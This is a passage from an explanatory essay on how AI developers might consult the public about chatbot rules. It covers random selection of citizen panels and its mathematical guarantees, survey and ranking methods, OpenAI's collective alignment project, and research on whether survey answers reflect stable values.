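2. It looks for the allowed panel that would most improve the lottery. Here that is Bea–Finn. With three panels at one third each, all six people have a chance of one third.
3. It repeats the search until no additional panel would help. In this case it can stop, because two seats among six people cannot give everyone more than a third.
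4. It draws one panel according to these chances.

The fairest lottery makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible. If several lotteries tie, LEXIMIN picks the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on. Drawing one of the five allowed panels at random would have given Cora and Dan a one-fifth chance each and everyone else a two-fifths chance.

Real quotas rarely permit equal chances. The table shows five of the ten panels.

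| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance under LEGACY | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

The volunteers LEGACY almost never chose had several traits that were overrepresented in the pool. They could not make up for their low chance of selection by volunteering more often. Flanigan and colleagues calculate that they would have to volunteer at about 100 times the average citizen's rate, which is impossible when that rate is 2 to 5 percent.

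LEXIMIN also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers converted LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines drew the three digits of the winning number. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

These methods equalise chances among volunteers. To equalise them across the population, an organiser would have to favour volunteers from groups that seldom volunteer. If 6 percent of graduates accept an invitation and 2 percent of other people do, a volunteer without a degree must be three times as likely as a graduate volunteer to get a seat. Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm for this in 2020. Organisers have no data on the people who ignored their letters, so the researchers compared the pool of volunteers with a public survey to estimate how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation.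 Their method assumes that everyone has some chance of accepting, so it cannot correct for the absence of people who would always refuse.

### Measuring how far a panel's choice falls short

A fairly drawn panel can still make a poor decision. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) compares a panel's choice with the population's by treating people and options as points in a space. The distance between a person and an option measures how much that person dislikes it. Distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The best option has the smallest total distance to the whole population, while the panel chooses the option with the smallest total distance to its own members.

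Metric distortion is how many times worse the panel's choice can be for the whole population than the best option. For any arrangement of people and options, one can divide the total distance of the panel's choice, averaged over the panels the lottery might draw, by the total distance of the best option. The distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 1 would mean that the panel always does as well as the population could.

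In the paper's example, a lottery draws a panel of two from ten people to decide among three options. There are 45 possible pairs.

| Option | Total distance to all ten people | Chance that a random pair chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 17/45 |
| Second | 39 | 2/5 |
| Third | 49 | 2/9 |

The average total distance of the chosen option is 17/45 × 101 + 2/5 × 39 + 2/9 × 49, or about 64.6. This is about 1.66 times the best option's total of 39. More than a third of pairs choose an option whose total distance is 2.6 times the best option's. The distortion of such a lottery is at least about 1.66, since another arrangement could give a higher ratio.

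Caragiannis and colleagues prove that if everyone in a population of n people has the same chance of a seat on a panel of k, the distortion is at most 3 − 2k/n. The proof needs only the triangle inequality.

- A person outside the panel is at most as far from Y as from X plus the gap between X and Y.
- For each panel member, that gap is no larger than the member's distance to X plus the member's distance to Y. The panel chose Y, so its members are on average no further from Y than from X. The gap is therefore at most twice the panel's average distance to X.
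- With equal chances, the panel's average distance to X equals the population's when averaged over all draws.

The n − k outsiders thus add at most 2(n − k)/n to a ratio of 1, so the ratio can be no higher than 3 − 2k/n. In the example this limit is 2.6, well above the actual 1.66. For a whole country, the limit is 3 to several decimal places whether the panel has one member or a thousand, so this result gives no reason to pay for a larger panel. It does favour a lottery over handpicking, because no rule that always returns the same small panel can guarantee a distortion much below 5, however typical its members look.

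### What a larger panel buys

Panel size starts to matter when the number of options is limited. Suppose a panel choosing among m options is drawn uniformly at random, so that every group of that size is equally likely to be picked. Its distortion is at most 1 + ε if it has on the order of (1/ε²) ln(m/ε) members, where ε is the shortfall the organiser will tolerate. For example, ε = 0.1 means 10 percent worse than the best. The population's size does not appear in the formula, just as it hardly affects the accuracy of a random survey. The number of options has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. Halving the tolerated shortfall requires somewhat more than four times as many people.

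"Of the order of" hides a constant, and the constant is large. These are approximate panel sizes from the formula in the paper's proof:

| Guaranteed distortion | 2 options | 10 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 2 | 70 | 90 | 150 |
| at most 1.5 | 320 | 400 | 630 |
| at most 1.1 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |

No organiser could hold a discussion among 10,000 people. But the figures are sizes guaranteed to suffice for any arrangement of people and options, and much smaller panels may also work. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that the required size must grow at nearly this rate under any selection method, but the constant in that proof is thousands of times smaller. The theory is therefore a much better guide to how the required size grows than to whether 50 people are enough.

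A simple vote illustrates ordinary cases better. Suppose a random panel chooses between options A and B by majority, and each person is at distance 0 from the option they favour and distance 1 from the other.

| Panel size | Chance of choosing A if 60% favour it | Average ratio to the best | Chance of choosing A if 52% favour it | Average ratio to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 1.12 | 55% | 1.04 |
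| 51 | 93% | 1.04 | 61% | 1.03 |
| 101 | 98% | 1.01 | 66% | 1.03 |

When the population splits 52 to 48, a panel of 101 contradicts the majority about a third of the time. The ratio still stays near 1 because B is nearly as good as A for the population. Small panels do well on this measure partly because they make most of their mistakes where those mistakes do the least harm. The ratio is enough for a developer who wants a broadly acceptable rule, but one who has promised to do what the majority wants needs to know how often a panel contradicts the majority.

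Caragiannis and colleagues also tested panels of up to 40 people on two sets of survey data, one with 32,561 Americans from 1994 and one with 2,498 Austrians from 2018. The average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as the panels grew. But the surveys did not record opinions on a common set of options, so the researchers used the people as the options and calculated the distances between them from personal characteristics (in the American data these included sex, race and education). The test shows that a small panel can identify a demographically typical person, which is only weak evidence about how well it would choose rules for a chatbot, particularly because the Anthropic Public Record found that region and education hardly divide Americans on most questions about AI.

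### Equal chances are not enough

The limit of 3 holds for any lottery that gives everyone the same chance of a seat, but equal chances alone do not guarantee a distortion close to 1. Caragiannis and colleagues show this with a population split evenly between two points. The lottery picks everybody at one point or everybody at the other, each with a chance of one half. Every person has the same chance of a seat, and the panel contains half the population, yet the distortion can come arbitrarily close to 2 because each possible panel includes people from only one point.

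LEXIMIN could have a mild form of this problem, since it is based only on individual chances of selection. In the example with six volunteers, it needed just three panels, so Anna might serve with Ed but never with Finn. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) explain in *Maximally Random Sortition* that LEXIMIN's lotteries generally contain few panels and can make some volunteers' selection depend heavily on whether others are selected. Their alternative makes every allowed panel equally likely. They compared the methods on data from 86 real assembly lotteries.

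In one test they removed a category of quotas, such as age, and checked whether the panels happened to satisfy it anyway. Panels from their method did so more often, mainly because some of LEXIMIN's lotteries contained no panel that satisfied the missing quotas. This matters for a panel on AI because the organiser may not know which traits divide people. Their panels also contained more distinct combinations of traits. However, their method gave people less equal chances of selection, with the lowest individual chance averaging 3.4 percent across 47 lotteries, against 8.0 percent under LEXIMIN.

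A second version of their method keeps LEXIMIN's individual chances and spreads the lottery over as many panels as it can. In the small example, Cora–Dan would keep its chance of one third, and each of the other four panels would get one sixth. Panels drawn this way were almost as varied as those from the first version. The second version looks like the best available compromise, but the program finished within its time limit on only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

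Volunteers usually report their own traits, so they can lie about them. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that LEXIMIN is vulnerable to this because it raises low chances of selection without regard for high ones. A volunteer who falsely claims a scarce combination of traits can become almost certain of a seat. An activist group or a competitor might well try this if the panel's decision will shape a popular chatbot.

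### When one draw goes wrong

Distortion is an average over all possible panels, but a developer usually draws only one. Suppose 80 percent of a population favour B and 20 percent favour A, with distances of 0 and 1 as before. A random panel of 11 has a majority for A about 1.2 percent of the time, and it then chooses an option four times as bad for the population as B. With a smaller minority, the wrong choice is less likely but worse. In principle, a uniformly random panel could consist entirely of a few people with unusual views, and its choice could be worse than the best option by a factor approaching the size of the population.

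Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, prove that the chance of a random panel making a very bad choice falls quickly as the panel grows. If the average distance between the population and the best option is one unit, their formula implies that in at least 99 percent of draws, a panel of 33 chooses an option within four units of the best one, and a panel of 79 chooses one within three units. This holds even if the number of options is infinite.

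Fair Greedy Capture, an algorithm by Ebadian and Micha, limits how unrepresentative any single draw can be. Suppose there are 100 people and 10 seats, so each seat represents 10 people. A circle grows around each person at the same speed. As soon as one circle contains 10 people, the algorithm picks one of them at random for the panel and sets the other nine aside. The circles then keep growing among the remaining 90 people, and the process repeats until the panel is full. Each person has a one in ten chance of a seat, and 20 people who share exactly the same position are certain to get at least two seats. An ordinary random draw would leave those 20 people without a seat about one time in ten.

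Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no panel of three or more people drawn in this way can choose an option more than 127 times as bad as the best. That limit is far too high to be reassuring in practice, but it is useful because it doesn't grow with the population, and the true limit may be much lower. About 8.3 percent of people in the American survey data had identical characteristics, and ordinary random draws sometimes did poorly because they chose too few of them. Fair Greedy Capture avoided this and also had lower distortion on average.

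The algorithm needs everyone's preferences as input before it can draw the panel. Brustle and colleagues consider only uniformly random panels because an organiser can't easily observe or verify those preferences. An organiser could use demographic traits instead, which may predict views on AI poorly, or give volunteers a questionnaire, which they could answer strategically.

### Decisions with many dimensions

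An AI constitution involves many choices. Brustle and colleagues study decisions with many parts, and they measure how well a panel represents the population by Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If the panel's views are piles of earth along a scale, this distance is the least work needed to reshape them into the population's piles, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it travels.

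Suppose the scale runs from 0 (the chatbot should never refuse a legal request) to 1 (it should refuse whenever in doubt), and the population is split evenly between the two ends. If a panel has 60 percent of its members at 0 and 40 percent at 1, a tenth of its members would have to move from 0 to 1 to match the population, so the distance is 0.1. If the panel has half its members at 0 and half at 0.8, half would have to move by 0.2, so the distance is also 0.1. The distance therefore depends on both the proportions of members holding each view and the positions of those views on the scale. A panel is ε-representative if its distance from the population is at most ε.

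Their main application is a budget that a panel divides among m projects. A panel on the order of (1/ε²) × m × log(1/ε) people is enough to bring the result within ε of the best possible, on a scale where each person's dissatisfaction runs from 0 to 1. They also prove that the panel size must grow at least as fast as m/ε². Doubling the number of projects therefore roughly doubles the panel needed. They find the same pattern when the panel chooses a point in a space with several dimensions.

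The panel size grows in proportion to the number of dials, which is consistent with the finding that the number of options hardly matters. One dial with 10 settings offers 10 options, and three such dials offer 1,000. That is 100 times as many options, but the panel only needs to be three times as large because its size grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

Neither paper considers constitutions, so what follows is an inference. A panel that accepts or rejects each of 30 principles is choosing among 2^30, or about a billion, possible constitutions. By the formula of Caragiannis and colleagues, a panel of about 320 people guarantees a distortion of at most 1.5 for one principle, and a panel of about 1,300 guarantees the same for thirty.

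Whether a real panel would have to grow that much depends on how many of the principles each member cares about. In the example Brustle and colleagues use to prove that growth is unavoidable, each person cares about only one project. If each member of a panel of 150 cared about only one of 30 principles, an average of five people would effectively decide each principle. If every member had firm views on all 30, the whole panel would decide each one. Even then, if the population were split 60–40 on every principle, a panel of 51 would be expected to decide about two of the 30 against the majority. A small panel is therefore better suited to a few general questions, such as whether a chatbot should volunteer political opinions, than to approving a long document line by line.

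### Where real panels depart from the theory

The strongest of these results assume that panel members are drawn uniformly at random from the whole population, but real panels are drawn from the few percent who volunteer. Applied to such a panel, the theorems show how close it comes to the wishes of people who would accept an invitation. Suppose 52 percent of the population favour B, but supporters of A are 15 percent more likely to volunteer. A then has 51.5 percent support among volunteers, so a larger panel is more likely to choose A, which is the wrong result. Quotas may correct part of this bias, but Brustle and colleagues leave the effect of quotas on panel size as an open problem.

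The theory also takes the options as given. Distortion compares the panel's choice with the best option on the list, so a panel that picks the best of several bad options still has a distortion of 1, the perfect score. A larger panel cannot correct the influence of whoever wrote the list. Many panels draft their own recommendations instead. Brustle and colleagues allow infinitely many options, such as all the ways to divide money among projects, but this does not fully cover panels that write their own options, because somebody still has to name the projects first.

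A further assumption is that the panel finds the best option for its own members. Brustle and colleagues doubt this, because members may run out of time or argue strategically. In their budget model, if the panel's choice is 20 percent worse than the best option for its members, the guarantee for the population is also about 20 percent worse, and adding members doesn't reduce that part of the error. If members only rank the options, their rankings don't show how strongly they feel, and the best guarantee Caragiannis and colleagues can then give with a non-random voting rule is a distortion of about 3. Discussion may also change what members want, which these models leave out.

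### Minorities on a small panel

A group that makes up 2 percent of the population should, in proportion to its size, have one member on a panel of 50. But if the panel is chosen at random, each seat has a 98 percent chance of going to someone outside the group, so the chance that the panel includes no one from the group is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent.

| Group's share of the population | Panel of 12 | Panel of 50 | Panel of 150 |
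|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 61% | 22% |
| 2% | 78% | 36% | 5% |
| 5% | 54% | 8% | under 0.1% |

*Chance that a random panel contains nobody from the group*

Leaving a small minority off a panel barely affects metric distortion. Suppose 98 percent of people are at distance 10 from option A and 10.1 from option B, so they hardly care which one wins. The other 2 percent are at distance 18 from A and 8 from B. For every 100 people, the total distance is 1,016 for A and 1,005.8 for B, so B is the better option. A random panel of 50 has nobody from the minority 36 percent of the time, and such a panel chooses A. That choice is only 1 percent worse than the best by total distance, even though A is more than twice as far from the minority as B is.

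Caragiannis and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest total is only one possible goal, and suggest making the outcome as good as possible for the worst-off person instead. An organiser can also use a quota to reserve a seat for the group, if somebody thought to list it. Such a group might be people who rely on a chatbot because they are blind, or speakers of a language that the model handles badly. In the example, one minority member is enough to change the panel's choice to B, but only if the panel adds up how strongly its members feel. If it decides by majority vote, A wins 49 to 1.

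## What people are asked and whether their answers are values

Even if a panel mirrors its population exactly, its answers depend on what it is asked. Suppose a developer wants to know how its chatbot should respond when a user who plans to fast for five days asks for a schedule. The developer can have people rate general principles, rank finished responses, write statements and compare them with other people's, or explain what a good response would do. These methods record different things, so the same people can appear to agree under one method and disagree under another.

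### Four ways of asking

Rating principles is quick, so one short survey can cover most of what a constitution contains. But people seldom reject a principle that sounds decent. If 90 percent endorse "respect the user's choices" and 88 percent endorse "protect users from harm", at least 78 percent must endorse both, and the developer still doesn't know whether the chatbot should write the schedule. Ratings are a good way to find principles that many people dislike, but a poor way to learn which of two popular principles should give way when they conflict.

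People who rank finished responses have to settle the conflict between values, at least for one case. A participant who ranks a schedule with a medical warning above a flat refusal has decided how much risk is acceptable in that case, but her ranking doesn't show why. She may have wanted the warning, liked the friendly tone or preferred the shorter text, and each reason implies a different rule for the next case. She can also choose only among the responses she is given.

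A wiki survey lets participants add their own options. In the version that Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy described in *Wiki Surveys* (2015), a participant sees two statements and picks one, says she can't decide, or adds a statement for others to compare. Each statement's score estimates how often participants would pick it over another chosen at random. The New York mayor's office started with 25 ideas when it used a wiki survey for the city's sustainability plan. Residents added several hundred more, including eight of the ten that scored best.

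CIP ran a wiki survey for OpenAI in 2023, in which about 1,000 Americans, selected to match the country's demographics, compared pairs of statements about what mattered most in making AI safe for the public. (The platform behind Anthropic's public constitution also collects participants' own statements, but people vote on them one at a time.) Such a survey ranks priorities. A company can learn from the ranking that people worry more about one risk than another, but it can often work on both, and the ranking doesn't show how a chatbot should answer anyone. The scores also depend on the assumption that a statement that beats some of the others would do about as well against the rest, because two hundred statements make 19,900 possible pairs, most of which few or no participants will see.

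Asking people for their reasons comes closest to giving developers what they need to write rules, because a reason can apply to new cases. The answers also take the most work to analyse, because people differ in how well they can explain their reasons and somebody has to decide what each answer means.

### One word, several demands

For *The PRISM alignment dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about what they wanted from AI. One question asked participants to describe in two to five sentences how a model should always behave. The researchers then recorded how participants rated the responses in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models.

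Two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute analysed those 1,500 descriptions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, and one of them sorted every answer by the values it mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49 percent of answers, and no other value reached a quarter. Most people who asked for truth wrote only "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted every side of a question so that they could judge for themselves, some wanted the consensus of experts with sources, and others wanted claims that had passed a process such as peer review. A few wanted unpopular facts without "political correctness". A chatbot that follows expert consensus on a disputed medical question satisfies people who asked for that consensus, but those who wanted unpopular facts may think it is censoring them.

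Asking people to rate truthfulness would have hidden these differences, but the open question doesn't show how many people value it. The answers averaged 40 words, and people tend to leave out what they take for granted, so the 51 percent who didn't mention truthfulness weren't rejecting it. The 49 percent figure measures how many people thought of truth first, perhaps after reading about chatbots that invent facts.

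The wording of the question also affected the answers. The question mentioned that a model might behave differently in professional work and in storytelling, and many of the 12 percent who asked for models to adapt made the same distinction. People also disagreed about some values without being prompted. Of the 15 percent who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent didn't. Of the 11 percent who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will produce), 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent opposed them.

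People don't always agree on how to interpret open answers. A second person independently sorted a tenth of the descriptions, and their agreement with the main reader was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with the main reader about as well as the second person did. Nine of the ten most frequent values were the same for the model and the human reader, so the broad picture is fairly reliable, but the level of agreement is a reason to doubt small differences in the percentages.

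The researchers also checked 50 of the conversations for accuracy. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of these contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had picked the response with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but such choices are easy to explain, because people who want the truth can't reward it when they don't know it. A developer that trained a model on those choices would make it slightly less truthful, even though the participants may well have asked for truth in the survey.

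### OpenAI's collective alignment project

OpenAI built its 2025 consultation around rankings. In earlier pilot studies, about 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI says in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that the pilots led to some changes in that February's version but did not yet reflect broad perspectives. For the new project, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

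OpenAI gave participants prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, each related to some part of the Model Spec, rather than asking them to read the document. For each prompt, it generated three responses meant to reflect different realistic opinions about the best answer, and added a fourth from GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts, ranking the four responses, explaining the ranking, and scoring criteria for a good response.

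To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, rank the same four responses by applying the Model Spec's rules. OpenAI calls this tool the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

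### What the 80 percent measures

The 80 percent figure comes from comparing two sets of rankings. It doesn't mean that 80 percent of the public approves of the Model Spec, because nobody in the study gave an opinion of the Model Spec. The figure could be high for several reasons even if few people approved.

Four responses make six pairs. If agreement means putting a pair in the same order, as OpenAI's researchers counted it in a later study, random ranking would score 50 percent. If one response is so plainly bad that every participant and the ranker put it last, they agree on three pairs automatically. Agreement on only 60 percent of the other three would then bring the total to 80 percent. The average therefore can't show how well the Model Spec does on the choices that divide people, which are the ones a consultation is for.

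The ranker is also a poor proxy for the Model Spec's text. OpenAI notes that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Its rankings might match participants' because of that training, and they might have matched nearly as well under a different set of rules. Running the same model without the Model Spec would show how much the document contributes to the agreement, but OpenAI's post reports only the result with it.

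Models also apply written rules unreliably. *SpecEval* (2025) audited how well 16 models' responses followed developers' published rules, focusing on cases where the developer's own model was the judge. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent adherence to OpenAI's rules and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. That test involved an older model, and writing a response is a different task from ranking four responses. But OpenAI also found large gaps between participants and the ranker on politics, and some of that gap could come from the ranker misapplying the rules rather than from participants disagreeing with them.

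Finally, people can prefer the same response without agreeing on the rule behind it. Someone may rank a balanced answer on immigration first because she values balance, or because the one-sided answers favored the side she opposes. Only the first reason would count as support for a rule in the Model Spec that requires balance.

### From rankings to rules

A participant's ranking of responses can be consistent with many different rules. If participants prefer a campaign speech for a named candidate to a refusal, they may want the chatbot to write any legal text, any political text, or political text only for a general audience. OpenAI tried two ways of inferring rules from rankings, concentrating on the largest gaps.

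In the automated method, a reasoning model read the disagreements and participants' explanations and proposed changes to the Model Spec. The ranker then ranked the responses again under the amended text, and the method kept the changes that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other method, a researcher read the same material and proposed changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, this method can't scale to a million people, because a researcher can't read that many explanations.

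The automated method is circular in a way that is hard to fix. It selects the wording that makes one model rank as people do, and OpenAI says that results can change with the underlying model. Wording that works on GPT-5 Thinking might produce different rankings with its successor, or mean something else to a human reader.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the rankings couldn't show. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, where participants wanted what the Model Spec already intended, from changes of principle, and says that rules with higher authority are less likely to change. The outcomes below follow the wording in *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the project by the consulting firm OwnYourAI.

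| Subject | What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | allowing it | clarified that it is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people | many wanted more of it | declined, citing the risk of mass individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | a large share wanted it | deferred, pending research and product work |

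The change that went through clarified an existing permission. The two proposals that would have loosened a restriction were not adopted, at least at that stage. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, concludes that the company, not the public, largely determines the fundamental values. That conclusion is fair on this evidence, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. People who ranked a tailored political message highly were judging one message to one reader, and nobody asked them whether a machine should send a different message to each of 50 million voters.

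OpenAI criticises its own study for having participants judge behaviour in isolation, so they could approve of erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. The company also acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, that requiring English introduced selection bias, that one set of defaults can't satisfy people who disagree, and that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate. Its most serious admission is that it never showed participants the final proposals. A model or a researcher inferred what their rankings meant, and nobody asked them whether the inference was right. Checking would have taken little effort, and the earlier pilots had already shown people proposed rules.

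### The 2026 follow-up

OpenAI had not held a second consultation on the Model Spec by March 2026, when it wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the reasons behind the 2025 rankings, publishing the criteria that the same participants had scored. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each person rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add others. After cleaning, the data cover 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, with roughly 17 participants per prompt. With so few people on each prompt, the data are much better evidence of patterns across many prompts than of the right answer to any one.

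The criteria show conflicts that a ranking hides. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants on average favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold the user. The researchers also made a shorter version of the data, with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which omits both of these. In another prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list for this prompt includes staying neutral and expressing no personal opinions, but also affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would surely see a contradiction between these criteria, yet both remained after a process, run partly by language models, that was meant to remove contradictions.

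Turning criteria into a score requires further choices. Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. An added criterion rated +10 counts as much as a ready-made one that 16 people rated +5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. This protects unusual ideas but also gives one enthusiastic person a lot of influence. The researchers present the formula as one option among many.

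The researchers then tested whether the scores predict what people like. For 140 of the prompts, 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, ranked three responses: the earlier favourite, a rewrite guided by the criteria, and a rewrite aimed only at general quality. The scores predicted individual preferences weakly. In a pair of responses, a person preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores predicted the group's preferences fairly well, matching the average rankings for each prompt about 75 percent of the time.

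### Answers made up on the spot

Political scientists have doubted for sixty years that people have values before a survey asks about them. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, while random answers would have produced about 10. If some people have a firm opinion and the rest answer at random, this implies that about 30 percent have a firm opinion.

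When people were asked whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, their answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted those in 1958. If people had gradually changed their minds, their answers would have differed more after four years than after two. Random answering would produce the pattern found, and Converse called such responses non-attitudes. George Bishop and colleagues later demonstrated them more directly by asking people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which does not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

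Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that much of the instability comes from vague questions rather than a lack of real views. Someone with a settled view may answer a badly worded question differently on different days, and once Achen corrected for this error, the underlying attitudes looked much more stable. The dispute matters less to a developer than to someone judging voters, because a developer can't build a rule on an unstable answer whatever the cause. But if Achen is right, developers could get more stable answers by writing better questions.

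John Zaller offered a third account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), in which most people hold conflicting considerations on any subject and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A person asked about chatbots and political advertising might think of free speech on Monday and of a manipulative advert on Tuesday, and so give different answers. Both answers would be sincere and based on real considerations, but neither would report a fixed preference.

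The order of questions can change people's answers. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley had interviewers ask Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36 percent said yes. When it came after a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73 percent did. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55 and 75 percent. Presumably the question about American reporters brought fairness to mind, and people then felt bound to apply it. It would be odd to call the result from either order the true level of support.

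Most people have thought more about Russia than about whether a chatbot should write a tailored political message, so surveys on AI behaviour are probably at least as prone to order effects. Participants in OpenAI's study saw six ready-made criteria before they wrote any, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these may have anchored their answers. Randomising the order helps to spread the effect evenly and lets researchers measure it, but it doesn't reveal what people would have thought without any prompting.

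The standard reply is that a population can have stable opinions even when its members don't. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued this in *The Rational Public* (1992), after comparing more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had asked repeatedly over half a century. Overall opinion showed no significant change on more than half of them. This can happen because random answers cancel out. If 30 percent of people have firm views, which split 70 to 30 for option A, and the other 70 percent toss a coin, A gets 56 percent. That understates A's lead among people with firm views, but A still comes out ahead, and will again if the survey is repeated next month.

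But uncertain answers cancel out only if they are as likely to fall on one side as the other. Suppose the wording leads 60 percent of the undecided to choose B. A then gets 49 percent and loses, although people with firm views favour it by more than two to one. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, and the wrong result would be stable from month to month because everyone reads the same wording. Page and Shapiro's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that public opinion is noise than against the claim that the questioner shapes it.

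The improvement from 60 to 75 percent in OpenAI's follow-up could come from averaging out unstable answers, but it could equally come from lasting disagreement. If 60 percent of people always prefer one response and 40 percent always prefer the other, a score that favours the more popular response will match 60 percent of individuals and will match the majority every time. A developer can tell unstable answers from stable disagreement only by asking the same people the same question again. OpenAI brought back 685 of its original participants but gave them a different set of responses to rank.

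### When the format produces the finding

The Moral Machine is the best-known case of a survey whose format partly determined its results. Visitors to the website judged what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when every option would kill someone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people of high social status over those of low status.

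Each scenario offered two outcomes, and visitors could not say that age or status should play no part. Suppose that 80 percent of people hold that view, 15 percent would favour the young and 5 percent the old. If three-quarters of the 80 percent pick the young person when forced to choose, 75 percent of all answers will favour sparing the young, though most of the people who gave those answers would object to a car that took age into account. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this by adding an option to treat both sides equally, and most participants chose it for traits such as sex and social status. A German government commission had proposed in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age or sex.

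A forced choice shows which way people lean when they have to decide, and when the choice is between saving five people and saving one, that preference is what the moral question is about. Forced choices become a problem when a designer has an option that the participants didn't. A car's programmer can make it ignore people's ages. A developer can write a fifth response to a prompt or let users choose, while a participant who ranks four responses has to put one first even if she dislikes them all. OpenAI let participants say so in written explanations and criteria, but the Moral Machine, which showed them two pictures, did not.

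### Asking for the value itself

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to avoid both forced choices and slogans in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). They regard a value as a description of what a person pays attention to when choosing well. "Pro-life" and "pro-choice" don't count on this definition, because they name a side. Their method, moral graph elicitation, works like this:

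1. A participant reads a question that someone might put to a chatbot, for instance from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and says how the chatbot should respond.
2. A language model interviews the participant about what lies behind that answer, often by asking about a time when they faced a similar choice. It writes the result on a card, which might say that a good adviser notices which of the girl's fears are her own and which come from other people.
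3. Participants see pairs of other people's cards, with a short story about someone who moved from one value to the other, and judge whether that person became wiser.
4. Each agreed judgement becomes an arrow from one card to another for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows form the moral graph, and the values that most arrows lead towards count as the wisest.

The researchers tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. 89 percent of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89 percent thought the graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. The researchers also report that values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, such as those of women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, although these women had no extra votes.

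This is an attractive result, since an ordinary poll on abortion would have produced two camps, but it depends heavily on the definition of a value. A participant who believes that abortion is wrong because God forbids it holds a belief about what is right, and the interview turns that belief into a description of what to notice when giving advice. She may accept the card as a fair account of how she would talk to a frightened girl and still think it leaves out what matters most. The 89 percent figure measures how people felt about the process, and a conversation with a sympathetic interviewer can leave people content even if the card is inaccurate.

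The interviewer is a trained model with its own tendencies. If it steers many people towards the same therapeutic vocabulary, their cards will look alike, and the graph will show more agreement than there was. Klingefjord and colleagues let participants correct their cards, which helps with plain errors. It helps less if Zaller is right, because a person with mixed considerations may sincerely endorse any well-written card that draws on some of them. Researchers could test for this by interviewing each person twice, with models from different developers, and comparing the cards.

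## What deliberation changes and whom the panel then speaks for

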